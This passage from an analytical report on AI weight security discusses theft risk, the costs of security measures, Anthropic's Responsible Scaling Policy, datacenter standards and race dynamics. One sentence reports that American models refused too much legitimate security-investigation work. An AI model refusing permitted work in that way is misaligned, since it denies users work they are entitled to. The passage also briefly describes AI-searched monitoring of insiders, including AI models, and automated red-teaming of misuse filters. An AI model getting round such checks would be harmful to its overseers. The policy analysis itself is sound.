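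Product-level security has no comparable finishing point. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, studied a cycle in which defenders find attacks and repair the flaws behind them. If the number of possible attacks is fixed, every unsolved one keeps some chance of discovery, and repairs work and last, then defenders will eventually block them all. The number of rounds of testing they need is at most about

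ln(N/δ) ÷ ε

where N is the number of attacks, ε is the minimum chance of finding each remaining attack in a round, and δ is the acceptable chance of not having finished. With 1,000 attacks, a 1% chance of finding each and a 5% chance of not finishing, this gives about 990 rounds. A million attacks would take only about 1,680.

If new attacks keep appearing, defenders may always have some left to fix, even if they eventually fix each one. Chatbots have this problem because longer conversations and new tools create new attacks. A weight enclave that runs a small, fixed set of programs comes closer to having a fixed number of possible attacks, so spending on it is more likely to give lasting protection, provided the company doesn't keep changing the enclave.

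The same study separates spending that prevents an attack from spending that ends it sooner. Its numerical experiments show that faster repair can shorten a compromise without making one less likely. Faster repair helps against misuse of a product but does little once the weights have been stolen. The budget for protecting weights should therefore go mostly to prevention, while a product team can reasonably spend a larger share on detection and response.

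### One project or several

Some proposals go further than sharing a design. They would merge Western efforts into a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Tom and Rose, of the research group Forethought, examined whether this would be more secure. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have a larger budget and better access to government expertise.

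They give three reasons why a single project might still be no safer. It would be a more valuable target, so China might attack it harder and sooner, before its defences were ready. It might employ more people and use more buildings than the separate projects combined. And the government could provide strong security to several projects, or require it, without merging them.

In the worked example, if the five developers merged into one project that faced the same risks as each of them had, the yearly chance of a theft would fall from 89% to 36%. If harder attacks raised the risk on each route from 20% to 50%, the chance would be 75%, which is still lower than with five developers. But the merged project's model would probably be better than any of the five, so a theft would do more damage.

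The number of people with access to the weights can matter just as much. Suppose each of them has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the weights. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 26% across three companies with 100 such people each, and 63% for a single project with 1,000. A large project can avoid this higher risk by restricting access.

One reader commenting on the analysis argued that several projects would never be as secure as one, because the weakest would determine the overall result. This objection has some force, since five separate projects would each have to cut their risk to 8.5% to match a single project with a 36% risk. Another reader thought a fair comparison should hold total resources constant, in which case a single project would probably have fewer weak points. For example, it would need to check only one set of software.

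Tom and Rose conclude that a merger would probably make theft harder but more tempting, and that the net effect on China is unclear. They are more confident that a merger would stop less capable thieves. In Varian's terms, it raises both the attacker's costs and the value of success, and a state that badly wants the model may be willing to pay more. A reader replied that greater difficulty should discourage China too, which is true if China's motive stays the same, but Tom and Rose expect a merger to make China more eager.

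They believe, with little confidence, that a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate too much power in a few hands. They say one way they could be wrong is if only a single project can be protected well enough. They favour research on better security because it would help whether there is one project or several.

A government could also protect several developers' models in one place without merging the companies. IFP suggests starting with small pilot facilities for inference, which could house a model that turned out after training to be too dangerous to keep elsewhere. Rival developers could share the same guarded building while keeping their staff and research separate. They would need partitions strong enough to protect them from one another, and a backup site in case the building is attacked.

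## What security costs in speed and competitive position

A developer pays to construct a guarded building once, but the restrictions inside it slow work for as long as they are in place. Competitors without those restrictions can use the time to catch up. In a close race, the lost speed may matter more than the cost of construction.

### Isolated networks, slow approvals and single sites

Under the SL5 draft, a company would do its research on a network with no outside connections and block any code it has not approved. No measurement of how much this slows research appears to be public, though Anthropic may be close to having one. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of targets the company has met or changed, includes a plan to build a small mock-up of its research environment under "extreme security practices" to learn what such an environment would need and "what the productivity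 impact would be".

In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase from May to September to free up resources for ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and was running workloads in them to test how much they reduced productivity, but it has not published a figure. It also planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon. The project did little on physical security, so its tests may miss delays caused by escorts and bans on wireless devices.

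The cost of waiting for approvals is easier to estimate. If an experiment takes t hours of work, and the researcher then waits w hours for approval with nothing else to do, research runs at this fraction of its normal speed:

t ÷ (t + w)

If an experiment takes two working days and approval takes one, research runs at two-thirds of the speed it could reach without the wait. If approval takes an hour, it runs at 94%. Researchers running several experiments lose less, because they can work on one while another waits. But AI is making experiments shorter. If AI agents cut the two-day experiment to two hours and approval still takes an eight-hour day, research runs at a fifth of its possible speed. A company in that position would need automated checks, because human reviewers could not keep up.

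Keeping training at a single site also limits how many chips a developer can use for one run. Guo and Tomlinson explain that companies train across several datacenters to get around limits on power and cooling at each one, and to keep going when equipment fails. Microsoft connects distant sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables to train a model across them. Such links give attackers more places to intercept traffic, so the SL5 draft's rule that each enclave must fit within one facility improves security. But under that rule, a developer with two equal sites could use only half its chips for its largest training run. If effective computing power grows 15-fold a year, the rate used earlier, that puts the run about three months behind. A developer that could use only a quarter of its chips would be about six months behind. The other sites could still run experiments and serve older models.

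Preparing the security measures causes the longest delay. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy, explained the changes in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of building, within two years, models that would need protection from state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to have that protection ready in time without pausing development, "potentially for years", or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. A company that prepares its buildings and chips in advance could avoid much of that pause, but the restrictions would still slow its research.

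### Smaller teams, harder hiring and lost customers

When an AI developer divides its research into compartments, each researcher has fewer colleagues to consult. A hundred researchers form 4,950 possible pairs. If the company splits them into four closed groups of 25, only 1,200 pairs can discuss their work freely, about a quarter as many. Output should fall by much less than three quarters, because most pairs would never have worked together.

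Safety research may suffer more than other work. Researchers who study a model's inner workings or test ways to control it need broad access to the newest model and may want to export large amounts of data about it. Weight enclaves are designed to prevent this kind of access. A developer could give safety researchers their own machines inside the enclave, but they would still have to wait for approval to run new code.

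Vetting as strict as the SL5 draft's also makes hiring harder, because a leading researcher with several offers can choose an employer with less intrusive checks. Nobody seems to have measured how many would, and a company that competes mainly on salary could probably pay people enough to accept the vetting.

Security staff also have limited time. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's effort to meet its ASL-3 standard brought more attention to model weights, and especially to limits on outbound bandwidth. He calls the limits "a pretty good bet" but worries that they drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that protect against all kinds of attack. This is one person's judgement, but it comes from inside a company that tried concentrating on weights. Anthropic's decision in May to put ordinary improvements ahead of isolated networks is consistent with his view.

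Security at the product level can directly reduce a developer's sales. Anthropic agrees not to retain many customers' data. It says that offering this to everyone would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse, and it is changing how it retains data for certain future models. A hospital or law firm with strict confidentiality duties might then choose a developer that retains no data.

Developers also lose customers when their filters block legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in by OpenAI's models, it had to use a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work, according to five US senators who wrote to the administration in August 2026. Customers rarely notice most datacenter measures, such as encryption during use or limits on outgoing traffic. This is an advantage of focusing security there, at least for models that the developer can still sell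 from inside the protected area.

Some security work is getting faster as developers automate it. Anthropic built a system that searches for ways around its biological weapons filters, and compared it with the outside testers it had been paying to do the same job. The system matched or beat the best human attempt on all eight questions against each of three generations of filters. It took one to two days, while the human testers had taken weeks or months.

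### Measurements, estimates and guesses

| Cost | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing, with adapted software | Under 1% to 3% for inference, 10% to 13% for training | Measured on a single server |
| Filters against misuse | 23.7% more computing and 0.38 percentage points more refusals in an early version | Measured by Anthropic |
| Opening a 100-megawatt datacenter a year late | More than $500 million | Estimate |
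| Training at one of two equal sites | About three months | Calculation from growth rates |
| One-day approval of a two-day experiment | One-third less speed | Calculation for a researcher with nothing else to do |
| Protection from state-backed attackers within two years | A pause, "potentially for years" | Karnofsky's judgement |
| Research on an isolated network | No published figure | Anthropic's tests under way |

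The measured computing overhead from security is mostly small. Security's effects on research could be much larger, but estimates of them are still guesses. The most pessimistic guess comes from Karnofsky, who was explaining why his company, Anthropic, had dropped a commitment. It therefore deserves some caution, though he knows Anthropic's systems far better than outsiders do.

### Why a developer that acts alone loses ground

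Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival and new security rules slow it down by 20%. Each month it makes only 80% of its usual progress while the rival makes a full month's worth. The time until the rival catches up is

lead in months ÷ slowdown

or 30 months in this case. A 50% slowdown would use up the same lead in a year.

A theft can also end a lead, so some slowdown is worth accepting. If stolen weights would let a rival catch up at once, the largest slowdown worth accepting is

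cut in the yearly chance of theft × lead in months ÷ 12

In the earlier comparison of five developers, closing the datacenter route cut each developer's yearly risk from 36% to 20%. That reduction would justify a slowdown of up to 8% for a developer with a six-month lead, or up to 16% for one with a 12-month lead. If the risk on each route were only 2%, closing the datacenter route would justify a slowdown of about 1% for the developer with a six-month lead.

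The formula leaves out the harm a thief could do to everyone else. It also makes security look better for the developer than it is. Slowing down helps every rival catch up, but security only protects against rivals that would steal the weights or get them from a thief. An American developer whose closest competitor is another American company may gain very little competitive advantage from keeping out Chinese spies.

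Karnofsky thought a company that slowed down alone might persuade others to follow, but that people would more likely see it as raising a false alarm, because developers can no longer show that the risks are low but don't yet have convincing evidence that they are high. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

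### How Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice to the industry

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause if it could not protect a more capable model in time. But a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors did not adopt similar ones, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a capability threshold, because crossing one could force an expensive pause.

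Version 3.0 replaced this arrangement with two lists, one of measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do and one of measures that it recommends for the whole industry. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had met the ASL-3 standard alone and "at reasonable costs", but that stronger protections might prove "outright impossible to implement without collective action". Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest found, took effect on July 8 and keeps the two lists separate.

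| What a model can do | Anthropic's own security plans | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replace the rare experts needed to design new ones | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses | Security roughly at SL4 |
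| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Research on stronger security, and central records of all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, and controls that even the chief executive cannot get around |

The recommendation stops at SL4 even for a model that can automate AI research, for which the SL5 Task Force wants SL5. Anthropic would base the requirement on the strongest likely attacker outside a credible safety regime. Countries or companies inside the regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. On this view, a good international agreement would reduce the burden of security on its members, although they would need to be very confident in one another's honesty.

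Anthropic publishes its current security goals in a separate roadmap and describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments. As of October 19, the main security goal is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of important improvements across its systems by July 1, 2027. Anthropic's reason is that "we need to get a large number of small things right". A related goal is to establish "comprehensive, centralized records of all our critical AI development activities" by January 1, 2027, and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, including AI models. This monitoring should slow researchers less than approvals do, because nobody has to wait for permission.

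In October, Anthropic also added goals for the physical security of datacenters, as it builds more of its own. The policy's longer-term aim is "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers", but Anthropic promises only to complete research projects towards it.

Three further commitments depend on competitors:

- **A clear lead.** If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks.
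- **Careful competitors.** If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does.
- **A better method elsewhere.** If a competitor has a much more effective measure that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay.

These commitments depend on information that companies usually keep secret. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough to tell whether a commitment applies. A competitor might have excellent security but no safe way to prove it, because a detailed description would also help attackers.

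In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the new version of the policy as leaving "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. Williams and Freund were also negative at first, particularly about the loss of the commitment to pause, but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably not have kept. They fear that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

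The new policy describes Anthropic's incentives more accurately. But Anthropic would once have had to reach SL4 by itself or pause, and now SL4 has no deadline and depends on what competitors or governments do.

### Whether common standards would charge all rivals alike

If every developer had to meet the same datacenter standard, none would fall behind the others by meeting it. An equal slowdown would lengthen a leader's advantage in calendar time. If everyone worked 20% more slowly, a rival six months behind would need seven and a half months to reach the leader's present position.

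Such a standard would have to be developed first, since Guo and Tomlinson write that AI datacenters lack established security standards. Their draft, NIST SP 800-239, is an early step towards one. It divides a datacenter into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management. Its suggestions include stronger checks at the point where requests enter, extensive logging, confidential computing and human approval of critical actions. The draft is voluntary for private companies. NIST took public comments on it from July 27 to September 25.

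The draft leaves buildings, staff, the supply chain, the site perimeter, and power and cooling controls to a separate project. It therefore does not cover shielded rooms or staff vetting, which are among the measures that take longest to prepare and disrupt work most. It mentions limits on outgoing data rates in a single sentence, as an option for some high-security sites, and gives no cost figures. A company could probably follow the draft without slowing its research much, but it would still be far from able to stop a top-priority state operation.

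*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, compared widely used security standards with the needs of datacenters that train frontier models. It found that the existing standards work well in the settings for which their authors wrote them, but that none of those settings was AI training. The gaps include:

- **Internal traffic.** Traditional defences inspect data entering and leaving a network. In a training cluster, most data moves between chips, too fast for the usual inspection tools.
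- **Management systems.** Small controllers let administrators restart and update servers remotely. An attacker who takes over this management network can spread through the whole cluster.
- **Checkpoints.** During training, the system regularly saves a copy of the unfinished model so that it can recover from a failure. Each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the weights, and existing standards say too little about protecting it.
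- **Response to an attack.** Stopping a training run to investigate wastes expensive computing time. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a one-day halt of 25,000 chips costs $1.2 million, so an operator may hesitate to stop the run on a mere suspicion.

FAI recommends an overlay, a document that adapts an existing standard to a particular setting. Developers would start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and record where AI hardware needs something different. This should be quicker and cheaper than writing a new standard, because auditors and many companies already know the NIST controls. FAI studied only datacenters that train models and have a single owner and a single user, so a small developer that rents part of a shared facility would need further guidance.

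Even a complete standard would affect companies unequally. In the earlier invented example, installing a shared enclave design cost each developer $100 million. That is 1% of a year's revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $500 million. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. Exempting them completely would be risky if one had a model near the frontier, because a thief could target that company instead. Setting requirements by what a model can do would make more sense. Small companies that use publicly downloadable models would then pay nothing to protect the weights.

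Foreign sites would also be more expensive to bring up to the standard. A US developer may find it harder to vet local technicians abroad, and the host country's laws could give its officials access to the building. Developers could serve foreign customers from a few guarded sites at home, but some customers must keep their data in their own country or region. Guo and Tomlinson list the EU's privacy rules and reports on where data is stored among the demands datacenters already face. If a developer cannot meet the standard in Europe, it may have to offer European customers an older model or none.

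A national standard also doesn't apply to foreign competitors. If American developers all work 20% more slowly and a Chinese company 12 months behind does not, the Chinese company catches up in five years. At a 50% slowdown, it takes two. These figures don't account for theft, which the standard is meant to prevent. If thefts were frequent, stopping them could slow the Chinese company more than the standard slows the American ones.

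Smaller developers also worry about who writes the rules. In August 2026, the White House and a group of leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the White House does not plan to publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that a developer can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where even the developer's employees have limited access to it. A company that uses its newest model to help build the next one could therefore lose up to a month of faster research, in addition to launching later.

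The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, which could help companies trying to catch up because they would face fewer obstacles. It could also hurt them if customers prefer models that the government appears to have approved. Without the framework's text, smaller developers cannot tell whether it covers their models, so they cannot plan for the delay.

### Sudden restrictions and Chinese models

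Customers can plan around a review period they know about in advance, but not around a sudden ban. The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, which barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on June 26, and the department lifted the restrictions on June 30. OpenAI also limited access to its new GPT-5.6 model after talks with the administration.

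The senators warned in their letter of August 3 that unpredictable decisions like these push customers towards Chinese models. A business that builds its work around an American model now has to consider that it could lose access to it overnight. Chinese models are cheap, widely available and easy to deploy. When their weights are public, a customer can run them on its own machines, where an order to the developer has no effect. The senators added that the share price of one Chinese AI developer under US trade restrictions roughly doubled after the June order.

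A share price reflects what investors expect, so it is weak evidence that many customers switched. Low prices would also have attracted some of them anyway. The warning is still plausible, because companies dislike depending on a supplier that might cut off service without notice. The senators supported restrictions where there is a serious risk, but asked for public criteria, notice and a way for companies to respond. Better identity checks would have helped, since Anthropic could then have cut off only the users that the order named.

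### Whether secure weights slow a race or speed it up

Security also affects how badly rivals want to win. Suppose two countries are competing to build a decisive AI model. A country that has the only copy gains W, its rival loses D, and neither gains or loses if both have the model. If the loser has a chance p of stealing the winner's weights, the difference between winning and losing is

(1 − p) × (W + D)

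Cutting the chance of theft from 80% to 10% makes the expected gap between winning and losing the race 4.5 times as large. Both countries then have more reason to hurry and skip safety work, because the loser can no longer count on stealing a copy of the winner's model.

But the same improvement gives the winner more time to be careful. Suppose it has a six-month lead and any theft happens as soon as the model is ready. With an 80% chance of theft, the winner can expect to keep 1.2 months of its lead. With a 10% chance, it can expect to keep 5.4 months, which it could spend testing the model and fixing problems. A country that expects to lose its model immediately has little reason to delay for this work, since the thief may use the model without doing it.

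Higher stakes can speed up a race only if competitors are able to go faster. Leading developers are already spending heavily and competing hard for commercial reasons, so better security may not add much pressure, but it could make sabotage more attractive. A country that cannot steal its rival's model may try to damage the datacenter or corrupt the training data instead, and limits on outgoing data would not prevent either.

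The extra time is valuable only if the leader uses it for caution. Anthropic's promise to delay when it has a clear lead would not apply if another American company were three weeks behind. Secure weights could keep a foreign rival six months behind while American companies still raced one another. The leader would be more likely to use the extra time for caution if those companies agreed to slow down together, or if their government required it.
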